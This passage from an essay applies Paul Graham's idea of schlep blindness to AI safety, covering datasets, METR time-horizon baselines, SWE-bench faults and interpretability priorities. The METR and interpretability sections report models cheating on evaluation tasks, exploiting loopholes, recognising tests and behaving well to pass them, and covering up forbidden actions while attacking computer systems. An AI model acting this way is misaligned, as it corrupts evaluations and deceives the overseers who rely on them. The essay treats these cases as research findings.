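# Schlep blindness and the neglect of tedious AI safety work

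## Graham's essay and how the idea reached AI safety

Schlep blindness is the unconscious failure to notice a good idea because it would involve tedious, unpleasant work. Paul Graham, a programmer who co-founded the startup investor Y Combinator, introduced the term in 2012 to explain why startup founders overlooked valuable problems. Several people in AI safety have since similarly argued, mostly without citing Graham, that researchers in their field choose clever projects and leave dull, useful ones undone.

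AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from AI systems, and it includes alignment, which means making systems do what people intend. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) drew on over 100 experts to review the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do and what risks it brings. According to IISD's *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions*, the practices they recommend include capability evaluations, which are structured tests of what a system can do. Much of the work behind such practices is routine, such as writing test questions, collecting human baselines (records of how people perform on the same tasks), and research engineering, which means building and repairing the software that experiments run on. The argument about schleps is that this kind of work is neglected, meaning that it gets little effort relative to its importance.

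### The argument about startups

Graham (2012) begins *Schlep Blindness* by defining a schlep, a word American English took from Yiddish, as a tedious, unpleasant task. Graham writes that nobody likes schleps, but programmers especially dislike them. Most programmers who start companies wish they could make money by just writing clever software and putting it on a server, without talking to users, negotiating with other companies or dealing with other people's broken code. In 1995 Graham was still trying to believe this was possible, but soon learned that business more or less consists of schleps.

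Graham also argues that much of people's dislike of tedious work is unconscious, so they never weigh an unpleasant idea against a pleasant one. He compares this to physical fitness. Most people don't consciously decide against becoming as fit as an Olympic athlete, because they unconsciously shrink from the training before they consider it.

Graham's main example is Stripe, a company that processes online payments. For over a decade before Stripe, thousands of programmers must have known how painful it was to handle payments on a website. Yet when they founded companies, they built recipe sites and listings of local events. Graham doubts that anyone who applied to Y Combinator with a recipe site had considered fixing payments and chosen recipes instead. Fixing payments meant making deals with banks, handling fraud, keeping out intruders and complying with regulations, and he thinks the prospect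 of that work put applicants off before they were fully aware of the idea.

Graham infers from this that a frightening idea is doubly valuable. Besides its intrinsic value, it is like an undervalued stock because fewer founders compete for it. Graham (2012) added in *How to Get Startup Ideas*, a follow-up published that November, that Stripe may even have had less pain overall than a company with an easier idea would have. Fear of payments kept most people away, and users wanted the product so badly that Stripe hardly had to look for them.

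Graham defines a schlep as a tedious task, but the schleps he describes in the Stripe case are mostly intimidating. The November essay makes the distinction explicit. A "schlep filter" keeps founders from problems they fear, and an "unsexy filter" keeps them from problems they despise. Graham considers the schlep filter nearly useless, because any sufficiently good idea will eventually involve as many schleps. He finds the unsexy filter more useful, because people at the leading edge of a fast-changing field have tastes that correlate somewhat with what is valuable, and they work with more enthusiasm on what they like. The distinction matters when the argument is applied to research, because some of the work, such as labelling thousands of examples for a dataset, is dull but frightens hardly anyone.

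Graham offers two remedies. He rates ignorance highest, because founders who knew in advance what obstacles they would meet might never start. He suggests this is one reason the most successful startups so often have young founders. Young founders do not know how much they can grow, but they also do not know how much they will need to, and the two mistakes cancel. Older founders make only the first mistake.

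Ignorance does not help when anyone can see the schleps an idea involves, and nobody can choose to be ignorant anyway. For such ideas, Graham recommends asking what problem you wish someone else would solve for you, instead of what problem you should solve. A programmer who had asked this before Stripe existed would have wished for Stripe almost at once.

He also cautions that founders should not seek out unpleasant work for its own sake, but should never shrink from it when it is on the path to something great. The November essay seems to conflict slightly with this, since there Graham tells people who need a new idea to look for ones that are unsexy or involve schleps. The two are consistent if the later advice is only about where to look, and any idea found there must still be judged on its merits. Graham calls such recipes a plan B and would rather people build what seems interesting.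 He also advises founders to err on the side of markets with competitors, because a crowded market shows that demand exists. By that standard, a lack of competitors is poor evidence that an idea is valuable. Stripe was a good idea because people badly wanted someone to fix payments, and having no rivals was an additional advantage.

### Three claims and the evidence for them

The essay runs together three claims that one can accept or reject separately:

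1. People avoid tedious and unpleasant work.
2. They do not notice that they are avoiding it.
3. Such work is therefore undervalued, so whoever takes it up gets an unusually good return.

Graham's evidence is anecdotal: his own change of mind in 1995, the founders he has met, and Stripe, which is one success picked in hindsight. He gives no count of founders who took on banks and regulators and failed, and he is guessing when he says the recipe-site applicants never considered working on payments. Some of them may have considered it, concluded that no bank would deal with them, and sensibly moved on.

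Psychologists have tested something close to the claim about avoidance. In the demand selection task, people classify digits by one of two rules and repeatedly choose between two options, one of which makes them switch rules more often. In *The transdiagnostic structure of mental effort avoidance*, participants chose the option with less switching 65% of the time on average, where indifference would give 50%. Experimenters do not tell participants that one option is harder, so the result partly fits Graham's picture of avoidance that people do not notice. But according to *Is it cognitive effort you measure?*, several participants do detect the difference, and some evidence suggests that they then avoid the harder option more.

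A bigger problem with using such results here is that the option requiring less mental effort can be the more tedious one, as it is in the digit task. Lachman, Hadar and Hertz (2022), in *Cost–benefit considerations have limited effect on the decision to exert cognitive effort*, found something similar with student programmers. They asked first-year students to apply the same operation to between one and 15 lists of numbers. Students could write a reusable function, which takes more thought at the start, or copy the same code and edit it for each list. Of 39 students, 22 never wrote a function, even when there were 15 lists. They may have been avoiding the thinking, or, as Lachman and colleagues allow, copying may have felt just as easy, but in either case the tedium did not deter them.

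In a second experiment, 50 third-year students only described how they would solve the tasks, knowing that they would later have to code two of them. All of them planned to use a function at least once, and 24 planned to use one whenever there was more than one list. These students had taken more advanced courses, so the groups are not strictly comparable. Still, the gap between what people plan and do gives Graham's second claim some indirect support. The copying counts against any simple version of his first claim.

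Tedious work can be undervalued whether or not people avoid it unconsciously. If every founder had considered fixing payments and openly declined out of distaste, payments would still have gone unfixed. The remedy does depend on whether the avoidance is unconscious, because money or prestige can overcome open distaste but do little for someone who never sees the idea. Work is undervalued only if people avoid it more than its actual drawbacks justify. Avoidance alone cannot establish this, since some work is unpopular because it is a poor use of time.

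### From startups to research

The idea reached academia within months. *Schlep blindness in statistics* (2012) appeared that May on Simply Statistics, a blog by three biostatistics professors, Leek, Peng and Irizarry (*About this blog*). According to the post, a statistician can devise a model, estimate its parameters and publish the result without much trouble. The schlep comes afterwards, in writing fast code that implements the method, debugging it, making it foolproof and fixing the bugs that users report. The post attributes the neglect of this work to an academic culture that prizes cleverness, and asks whether applied statistics journals should give the schlep more weight.

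This mechanism differs from the blindness Graham describes, although the post quotes his passage about undervalued stocks with approval. A statistician who skips the debugging may see that the software needs work and that nobody will promote them for doing it. The stock analogy also fits less well here. Stripe's founders could collect the value they created because users paid them, but when a researcher maintains software, most of the benefit goes to other researchers. The work can therefore be undervalued and still not be worth doing for the person who does it.

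The term came nearest to AI safety in effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. Many of them work on AI safety. In October 2023, one member posted on the movement's online forum, crediting Graham and applying his idea to the movement as a whole. The member suspected that effective altruists' daily work looks too much like what nerds enjoy anyway.

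The suspicion rests on a selection argument. Suppose that an idea's value is at first unrelated to its attractiveness, since nothing ensures that important work is pleasant. Attractiveness means everything that draws people to an idea apart from the good it does, including status, salary and ease of funding. People take the attractive ideas first. They announce the ones that work and keep quiet about the ones that fail, because admitting failure is embarrassing and brings no reward. In time, people have taken most of the attractive ideas that work, so the valuable ideas left are mostly unattractive. Graham had made the same point in November 2012, when he wrote that the space of convenient startup ideas "has been stripped pretty clean".

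The premise about hidden failures matters a good deal, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose there are 400 ideas, 100 of each kind, and people try 80% of the attractive ones and 20% of the unattractive ones.

| Kind of idea | At the start | Left if every idea tried leaves the pool | Left if only successes leave the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive and valuable | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Attractive and worthless | 100 | 20 | 100 |
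| Unattractive and valuable | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| Unattractive and worthless | 100 | 80 | 100 |

In both versions, four fifths of the remaining valuable ideas are unattractive. But if failed ideas leave the pool along with successful ones, half of the remaining ideas of each kind are valuable, so an unattractive idea picked at random is no more likely to be valuable than an attractive one. Unattractive ideas are more likely to be valuable only when people hide their failures, because attractive ideas that have already failed still look untried. In that case, one in six of the remaining attractive ideas is valuable, compared with four in nine of the unattractive ones.

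Based on this argument, the forum post recommended that funders be more sceptical of the projects effective altruists typically like, that the movement give priority to ideas that sound like no fun, and that people announce their failed projects, with a small prize for the most embarrassing. On the numbers above, the case for preferring unattractive ideas weakens as people report failures more honestly. Funders would still have a separate reason to follow the advice, since someone who proposes a dull project is less likely to have talked themselves into it because they wanted to do it.

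Graham's remark about taste at the leading edge contradicts the starting assumption that value and attractiveness are unrelated. If experienced people's tastes track value even a little, attractive ideas began with an advantage, and unattractive ones come out ahead only after selection has removed that advantage. Readers of the post also objected that attractiveness varies from person to person, which makes personal fit relevant, meaning how productive and motivated someone would be in a particular kind of work. Most people dislike the quantitative research that effective altruists enjoy, so by the same reasoning it could count as neglected. The post itself ended with a similar qualification, recommending ideas that repel other people but not you.

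The post wasn't specifically about AI safety either. When asked for examples, its writer mentioned compiling lists and data, doing fieldwork in places with a low standard of living, and investigating corruption among powerful people in the movement. Only the first of these is tedious. The fieldwork is uncomfortable and the investigations could end a career, so "schlep" had by then come to mean more or less anything people would rather not do.

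### Schlep as a source of AI progress

The word has another use in writing about AI that is easy to confuse with this one. In the same month, October 2023, Ajeya Cotra published *Scale, schlep, and systems* on Planned Obsolescence, having drafted it with Kelsey Piper. Cotra attributes the rapid progress of language models largely to scale (training larger models on more data with more computation) and partly to schlep. By schlep she means the work of turning a language model into a usable system: finding better prompts, adding steps that check facts, collecting specialised datasets for further training, connecting the model to tools such as web search, and a lot of ordinary software engineering. One of her examples is ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users within two months of launch. It used the same basic technology as InstructGPT, an earlier system whose users were mostly a small community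 of researchers. Cotra attributes the difference to presentation, user experience and marketing.

This is a claim about what makes AI systems more useful and how much further they could go. Cotra argued that such work would probably still bring major economic change over the following decade even if nobody ever trained a larger model than GPT-4. She does not mention Graham, and her essay is not a call to do neglected work. Her forecast depends on the work getting attention, and she expects many people to be "trying hard" at it, some of them in well-funded companies.

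In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith uses the word in much the same sense but again connects it to scarcity. He considers how people might fail to get good alignment research from AI systems that are capable of it, and calls one possible cause "shlep-scarcity". AI systems are generally much better at tasks that developers have worked hard to make them good at. This work is specific to each task and includes building the software around the model, designing the interface and fixing problems in the model's training. If nobody does it for alignment research, the systems may do that research badly even though they could do it well. Carlsmith does not suggest that people would skip the work because it is tedious, or without noticing. He considers the risk extremely serious and admits he has no fancy response to it beyond people actually doing the work.

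## The case for taking on tedious safety work

Tedious work matters in AI safety mainly because other safety work depends on it. Researchers need examples to test whether a safeguard works, and they need to time people on the same tasks as an AI system before they can compare the two. Such work includes datasets, evaluations, shared software and everyday engineering. Its value does not by itself show that researchers overlook it because it is tedious.

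### Datasets

To build a dataset, people decide what examples it needs, collect and label them, and check the labels. Mistakes in this work may not show up until the system is in use. Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) interviewed 53 practitioners who build AI systems in India, the United States, and East and West Africa for *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*. They call these problems data cascades, defined as "compounding events causing negative, downstream effects from data issues". Of the practitioners, 92% reported at least one cascade, and 45.3% reported two or more in a given project.

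In one case, developers trained models to detect eye disease on images free of noise, because this gave high performance during development. In use, small specks of dust on the images caused the models to fail. Other cascades forced teams to repeat expensive work or abandon projects. Sambasivan and colleagues think most of these cascades were avoidable.

The study covers fields such as health and conservation, not alignment. Its 92% is the share of interviewees who recalled a cascade, and many of them were recruited through professional contacts, so it is weak evidence of how common cascades are across AI projects. The interviewees also understood that data quality matters. Sambasivan and colleagues blame the incentives in a field that rewards people for new models and treats data as grunt work. That supports Graham's claim that tedious work is undervalued, but not his claim that people fail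 to notice it.

More recent interviews suggest that data faults are now harder to trace. For *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems*, Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners at nine organisations, mostly in the car and telecoms industries. When a single model drives directly from camera images, engineers struggle to tell whether a mistake came from the images, the training data or the model.

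One engineer described checking the lane markings that annotators add to laser scans of roads. An automatic check misses some misplaced markings, and there are too many markings to inspect them all by hand. The team therefore trains a model on the annotations and re-examines the scans where the model's error is unusually large. This finds more mistakes than people could by hand, but the model learned from the same kind of annotations, so it tends to miss errors that the annotators made consistently. Gopinath and colleagues also found that teams own particular data sources or checks while nobody owns the whole chain. Work can therefore go undone even if everyone involved is diligent and sees the need for it. Alignment researchers also train and test systems on labelled examples, so they could plausibly run into the same problems, but neither study measures how often they do.

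GPQA, a set of difficult science questions from late 2023, shows what careful dataset work can achieve. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote its 448 multiple-choice questions. Other experts in the same field then tried to answer them, as did skilled people from outside the field, who could search the web freely and spent over 30 minutes on average. The experts got 65% right, or 74% after discounting errors identified in retrospect. The non-experts got 34%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four answers.

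A harder subset, GPQA Diamond, contains only questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. Only 198 questions met that standard, fewer than half of those the experts had written.

The gap between the two groups is useful for research on supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Non-experts can't easily check an AI system's answer to one of these questions by looking it up, but researchers can check it against the experts' answer. This lets researchers test whether a method of supervision, such as having two AI systems argue opposite sides, helps non-experts judge correctly. Without reliable answers, the researchers couldn't tell whether a non-expert was right or had been misled by the system.

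GPQA also lasted longer than many benchmarks. Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at the research group Epoch AI, argues that AI systems took about two years to saturate it, meaning they scored about as high as the questions allowed. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 saturated some supposedly hard mathematics benchmarks as soon as it came out. Burnham calls GPQA a high-effort benchmark. Experts tried each other's questions, so its makers knew, for example, that physicists found the chemistry questions really hard.

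### Human baselines and time horizons

Human baselines take even more labour when the tasks last for hours. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, built a set of software tasks called HCAST and timed professionals on them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) combined 97 of these tasks with seven long research-engineering tasks and 66 tasks that take people less than a minute, to measure AI progress on a single scale.

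Each HCAST task consists of instructions, the files needed to start and a program that scores the result. Somebody first completes the task to confirm it is possible. METR then hires professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt it in the same computing environment as AI agents. It records their screens and audio to prevent cheating, and pays bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than others.

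Kwa and colleagues used 286 of about 460 attempts on HCAST tasks. They left out failures and attempts with problems such as the use of banned AI tools. Some people failed because they lacked the right expertise, and others may have got bored or given up early to move on to tasks more likely to earn them a bonus. Kwa and colleagues took the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. For 21 tasks, they relied on researchers' estimates instead. Leaving out the failures makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, which understates what AI systems can do. Across all three sets of tasks, the study used over 800 baselines, which took people 2,529 hours.

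Each AI system then attempts every task about eight times, and Kwa and colleagues fit a curve to show how its success rate falls as tasks get longer:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the probability of success, t is the time the task takes people, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the system's 50% time horizon. For example, a system with a two-hour horizon and a β of 1 would have a two-thirds chance of completing a one-hour task and a one-third chance of completing a four-hour task. It would reach 80% reliability only on tasks of half an hour or less. The real systems' 80% horizons were similarly four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. The horizon describes how hard the tasks are for people, not how long a system can work unattended.

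On this measure, OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019 had a horizon of two seconds, and its o3 from 2025 about 110 minutes. The horizon of the best systems had doubled roughly every seven months. An ordinary benchmark could hardly have shown this, because any test hard enough for o3 would have been far too hard for GPT-2. The chart of these results now has a large audience. According to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), optimists cite it as evidence that machines will soon match skilled people, and worriers cite it as evidence of approaching catastrophe, though it covers only programming and AI research tasks and doesn't measure either outcome.

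In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a podcast interview recorded in September 2025, Rein, who worked on both GPQA and HCAST, guessed that the HCAST baselines had cost between tens of thousands and the low hundreds of thousands of dollars. He considered creating the tasks the most expensive and difficult part. Longer tasks are also harder to time, because METR must find people with more specialised skills, who cost more and fail more often.

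Evaluating one model takes METR at least one to two weeks, even after it has the tasks and baselines, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Staff use a small practice set to choose and adjust the software around the model, then launch about 1,000 runs. These would take about a day if nothing broke, but often the infrastructure fails or a task needs fixing. Several people then review suspicious runs by hand to check whether the model exploited a loophole.

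The tasks also need upkeep. When METR (2026) expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January, it removed 15 tasks and updated 53, generally because they had confusing descriptions, scoring errors or loopholes that models could exploit. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a mistake in its statistical model had lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

By then, AI systems were outgrowing the tasks. The January suite had 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, but METR had human completion times for only five of them and used estimates for the rest. It put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with a margin of error from 170 to 729. In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Only five tasks in the suite were that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. In June, METR could not give a reliable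 figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated. Its horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success.

Before Anthropic deployed Claude Mythos 5 in June, METR (2026) ran it on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still could not put an upper limit on its abilities. METR said it "would need to develop more hard, production-ready tasks" to do that by testing alone. It could easily give those tasks as its answer to Graham's question about what you wish someone else would do for you. For Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic and on past trends, and ran a few tests of its own. A lack of suitable tasks may not have been the only reason, but an outside evaluator that runs out of them has to depend more on the company it is evaluating.

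METR updated its measurements again in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes AI capabilities as getting harder to measure. The update includes more open-ended tasks and ones that METR estimates would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR also asked AI systems to design new evaluations, but its staff judged none of them useful, so the part Rein called hardest still needs people. METR had known about the shortage of long tasks for some time and said so repeatedly, and cost and difficulty explain the shortage well enough without schlep blindness.

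### What happens when checking falls short

The coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified still had faults after a lot of tedious checking. Its problems come from real bug reports in open-source software. An AI system changes the code, and automatic tests check whether the change works. When OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024, software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems, three people to each, and kept 500. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, 93 developers took part.

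OpenAI later audited 138 of the 500 problems, choosing ones that o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. Some tests demanded details that the problem description never mentioned. In one case, the tests required a function called get_annotation, so a correct fix failed unless it happened to use that name. In another, the tests covered three separate bugs, but the description mentioned only one.

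OpenAI audited only problems that o3 struggled with, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. The faulty problems it found make up about 82 of the 500, or 16%, and the true figure could be higher because OpenAI did not audit the rest. Epoch AI had previously estimated an error rate of 5–10%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which left about 95 problems unsolved, so faulty tests could account for most of the remaining failures.

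High scores had also become unreliable. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which OpenAI took as a sign that its training data had included the material. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same. By then, companies had been citing the scores for about 18 months. OpenAI tracks coding ability under its policy for managing severe risks, so faults like these could distort safety decisions. More careful checking in 2024 might have caught many of the bad tests, but it could not have stopped companies from training on public code.

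### Shared software and engineering

Every evaluation needs software that gives the model tools, lets it act, and scores the result. METR wrote its own, Vivaria, in 2023. In January 2026, it moved to Inspect, a widely used open-source framework from the UK government's AI Security Institute. Inspect provides shared components that evaluators would otherwise each have to build. Epoch AI, for example, uses Inspect's tool for viewing and editing files. It also uses an associated package, Inspect-SWE, to evaluate commercial coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex.

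METR's move also showed that this software can affect a result. On the same tasks, o3's estimated horizon was 94 minutes with Vivaria and 78 with Inspect, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 122 minutes with Vivaria and 164 with Inspect. These differences were within the margins of error, but when METR compared success rates task by task, two of the five models did significantly better with Vivaria. So if two organisations test the same model with different software and get different results, the software may explain part of the difference.

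Engineering had already become a bottleneck by 2021. That year, an Anthropic employee wrote in a public appeal for applicants that a shortage of great engineers was limiting the company's safety work more than a shortage of researchers. OpenAI had released GPT-3 the year before, and safety researchers could now run experiments where previously they could only make predictions. The experiments needed custom software, and some projects ran to millions of lines of code. Few people in the field had learned to work on such software.

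The employee suspected that many engineers stayed away because they imagined a job tidying up researchers' prototypes. At Anthropic, the employee wrote, the engineer and researcher roles had merged, and one of its purest researchers had spent a week rewriting the protocol that programs use to call one another. A recruitment appeal naturally stresses how badly an employer needs people, but the employee had heard from several other safety organisations that they badly needed people too.

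A shortage of engineers also slowed a more recent project, MirrorCode. Epoch AI developed this benchmark with METR to test whether AI systems can rebuild existing programs without seeing the original code. Tom Adamczewski, who was basically the only experienced engineer working on it full-time, said that having three would have sped it up a lot.

Researchers who do their own engineering can still resent it. One machine-learning researcher had assumed that only beginners spend most of their time on "stupid" problems, such as tools that break for no good reason. With experience, the researcher found that the problems took just as much time but changed from installing the software that runs a graphics card to finding the fault that makes a training run freeze across many machines. Handing the repairs to someone else rarely helps much, because all the context is hard to explain. The researcher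 expected this to hold for anyone doing new work in the field. A scientist with decades of experience agreed, though someone else replied that mathematics is different.

Of these accounts, this one comes closest to the avoidance Graham describes, although the researcher could hardly have missed problems that stopped the work. For years, the researcher did not count fixing these problems as "actual" research and felt terrible about the time it took. As a result, the researcher was tempted to search for an error message and try whatever came up, even when it would have been better to stop and understand the code. The researcher became more effective after accepting that most of the job was understanding and repairing code.

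## The case against choosing work because it is tedious

Some critics of the field think researchers avoid confusing problems far more than tedious ones. If the critics are right, telling researchers to look for tedious work could make this worse by giving them another reason to avoid confusing problems.

### Avoiding what is confusing

In late 2024, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that most AI safety researchers pick problems that are easy to make progress on, when they should pick the ones most likely to decide whether humanity survives. He calls this habit streetlighting, after the joke about a drunk who lost his keys in the park but searches under a streetlight because he can see there.

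He explains this partly by selection. Two hypothetical newcomers, Alice and Bob, have short grants. Alice studies how to get an AI system to report what it knows. After a few months she correctly sees that she is making no progress, and leaves for policy work. Bob studies debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides of a question for a human judge. He gets small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. It is easier to see that Bob is producing something than to tell whether it will matter. Across a whole field, this leaves most people working on easy problems, whether or not those are the important ones.

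Wentworth also thinks that people flinch from problems they don't know how to start on. Carol, a third newcomer, works on the same problem as Alice and realises that an AI system could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. She briefly wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without trusting the sensors. She sees nowhere to start, turns back to something easier, and only afterwards finds a reason for it. Wentworth does not mention Graham, but the example closely resembles Graham's account of programmers and payments, with confusion in place of tedium. Its implication for tedious work is nearly the opposite. Labelling data or repairing software gives a researcher daily tasks and visible results, so Carol might well turn back to that kind of work.

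Wentworth's Alice, Bob and Carol are invented, and he assumes that the field is streetlighting. He also concedes that selection would favour easy problems even if they were the right ones. Some readers doubted that researchers flinch from hard problems, since those who point out a new difficulty tend to win respect for it. Another reader replied that five years earlier people had said more or less openly that the real problems were too hard and that they needed to make a living, which sounds more like a conscious choice than a flinch. Another noted that theorists disagree about which problems are the hard core, and guessed that clinging to doomed approaches had harmed the field as much as streetlighting had.

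Tsvi Benson-Tilsen spent about a decade on what he considers the core problems of AGI alignment, such as what values are and how a mind comes to have them. In *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* (2025), he warns that such problems are usually illegible, meaning that other people struggle to see what the problem is or whether anyone is making progress. Researchers who work on them can therefore expect less funding, less mentorship and fewer collaborators. He recommends repeatedly drafting complete plans for a safe AI system and working out the fundamental reason each one fails, five or ten times as often as one otherwise would. He also accepts that the personal sacrifice may be too great, and would rather people admitted they don't want to make it than took a related job and convinced themselves that it addressed the hard part.

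When readers asked Benson-Tilsen what he thought of current alignment research, he compared the task to reaching the moon with the technology of ancient Greece. He likened most of today's work to making nicer sketches of the moon with the naked eye, and some attempts to understand neural networks from the inside to learning to grind stone, which might eventually lead to lenses. On this analogy, patient, laborious work contributes something, but far too slowly.

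In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Wei Dai (2025) calls a safety problem legible if the company leaders and policymakers who decide whether to release an AI system can recognise it. Illegible problems are obscure or fall into a common blind spot. Dai argues that researchers and funders tend to have the same blind spots as these decision-makers, so illegible problems are also the neglected ones. He points to open questions in philosophy, which one philosopher says AI researchers have little appetite for. Dai therefore thinks that making an illegible problem legible is worth more than working directly on either kind of problem.

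Much tedious work fares badly by this standard, because nobody needs persuading that a benchmark should have correct answers. Evaluations are different, since a good one can show leaders a danger they had missed. Even Benson-Tilsen, who thinks most alignment research barely counts as alignment research, says that really good work on making AI risks legible may matter more than alignment research, because it helps to slow AI development. A reader told Dai that people may have neglected many illegible problems for good reason, and the same may be true of dull ones.

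### The case for tractable work

One reply to Wentworth comes from the history of language models. Researchers long looked down on making models larger because it wasn't novel, and they hardly noticed an important early paper on how performance improves with scale. Critics insisted that neural networks were only imitating the surface of language. Yet unglamorous work on a method that many experts considered a dead end became the field's main way of making progress.

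Wentworth answered that alignment work is useful only if it still applies after AI methods change, and that most current work would not still apply. But he made a partial exception for interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. He said interpretability would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as it seemed to have. Two of the leading interpretability teams have since set less ambitious goals.

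*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, explains why a Google DeepMind team stopped aiming to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which split a network's internal activity into parts that people can hopefully interpret. It got better at reproducing the original activity from these parts, but could not say what that improvement was good for. It learned more from practical tests. For example, it expected classifiers built on the parts to handle unfamiliar data better, but they mostly did not. The team now ties each project to a task that can show whether a method works, and treats complete reverse-engineering as one bet among several.

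Its main example comes from Anthropic, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 suddenly showed no misbehaviour in alignment tests. The model had become better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a pattern linked to recognising tests from the model's internal activity, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. They had derived the pattern from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. The researchers were therefore able to partly repair a broken safety test with a very incomplete understanding of the model.

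Anthropic's interpretability team has moved the same way. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), written in December, says the team used to focus mainly on fully understanding how models work. Over the past year, the team has shifted towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, though it still does some basic science. The reasons are mostly urgent and practical. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who only read what a model writes may miss more. AI systems, including Claude, have also attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and researchers need to find out why.

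One product of this approach turns a model's internal activity into readable text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained one copy of a language model to describe the activity and another to reconstruct it from the description. The reconstruction can be good only if the description carries much of the information in the activity, but the training doesn't directly reward true descriptions. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model had recognised a test without saying so, and other methods supported the finding. Lindsey still considers tools of this kind too unreliable to be a primary line of defence.

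Critics could read the same change as streetlighting. A team with a very hard goal made slow progress and turned to work that produces results within 18 months and that its employer badly needs. Wentworth's selection model predicts this, and it happened in the part of the field he had most hope for. When Google DeepMind announced its change, one researcher complained that everyone seemed to have given up, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to explain in advance how their theories would produce results within ten years. Another replied that the vast majority of the world's progress comes from less ambitious, engineering-style work.

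The teams may also have misjudged how hard the ambitious goal is. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Many in the field had concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, partly because almost none of the neurons in the last layer of an early image model made sense. Cammarata blames weak tools and flaws in that model's design. He finds that, with ordinary improvements to the design, at least 99% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. He offers his view as a working hypothesis, and understanding single neurons does not amount to understanding a whole model. He reached it after many months of studying neurons and circuits, so making progress on a confusing problem may sometimes take laborious work.

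Anthropic's change of priorities cannot settle the argument, since both sides would have predicted it. A better test is whether the practical tools keep working as models become much more capable. Even that result would support choosing work with quick feedback, which need not be tedious. For example, training a model to describe its own internal activity in words is an inventive project that many researchers would enjoy.

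### Personal fit

Wentworth thinks people need roughly the ability and technical knowledge of a postdoctoral physicist to make any progress on the core problems. One reader, who didn't claim to be at that level, replied that graduates of average universities could still do plenty of useful work. For people below that level, the realistic alternative to dull work is often other tractable work they would like more.

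In reply to the forum post that applied schlep blindness to effective altruism, one reader argued that being really bad at something and finding it incredibly boring is a pretty strong reason to leave it to others. Groups also differ in which work they dislike. Most people who want to do good would happily help in a soup kitchen, where they meet the people they are feeding, but would hate to take a job they feel nothing for in order to donate the salary. Many effective altruists have the opposite preference. Another reader thought much of what Cotra calls schlep sounded like a lot of fun.

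A third reader said they could tolerate a lot of tedium with caffeine, nicotine and motivating music, but others had advised against it. The reader worried that other people would probably do the fun projects anyway, while the dull ones might never get done. The post's writer replied that people overestimate how much changes will affect their happiness, and that the movement should give more status to those who take on schleps.

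An example with invented numbers shows how much dislike it takes to outweigh neglect. Suppose that n people working on a problem produce a total value of V × ln(n), where V is the problem's importance. One more person then adds about V/n, so each extra person adds less than the one before.

| Problem | Importance (V) | People already working on it (n) | Value one more person adds (V/n) |
|---|---|---|---|
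| Dull | 60 | 2 | 30 |
| Attractive | 100 | 20 | 5 |

The dull problem is less important, yet joining it does six times as much good. Someone who dislikes the work and manages only a fraction f of their normal output adds about 30f, so working on the dull problem still does more good unless f is below one sixth. The approximation V/n overstates what a full-time recruit adds to a team of two (the exact figure is about 24, not 30), but the break-even point hardly changes.

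The dull problem's advantage comes entirely from how few people work on it. If 12 people were already working on it, a newcomer would add 5 there too, and even a slight dislike of the work would make the other problem the better choice. The formula also understates the risk of reluctance. Half a benchmark may be worth nothing, so someone who quits midway can add much less than one would expect from their hours. A bored checker can even do harm by approving faulty questions that other researchers then rely on.

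### Work that also helps build stronger systems

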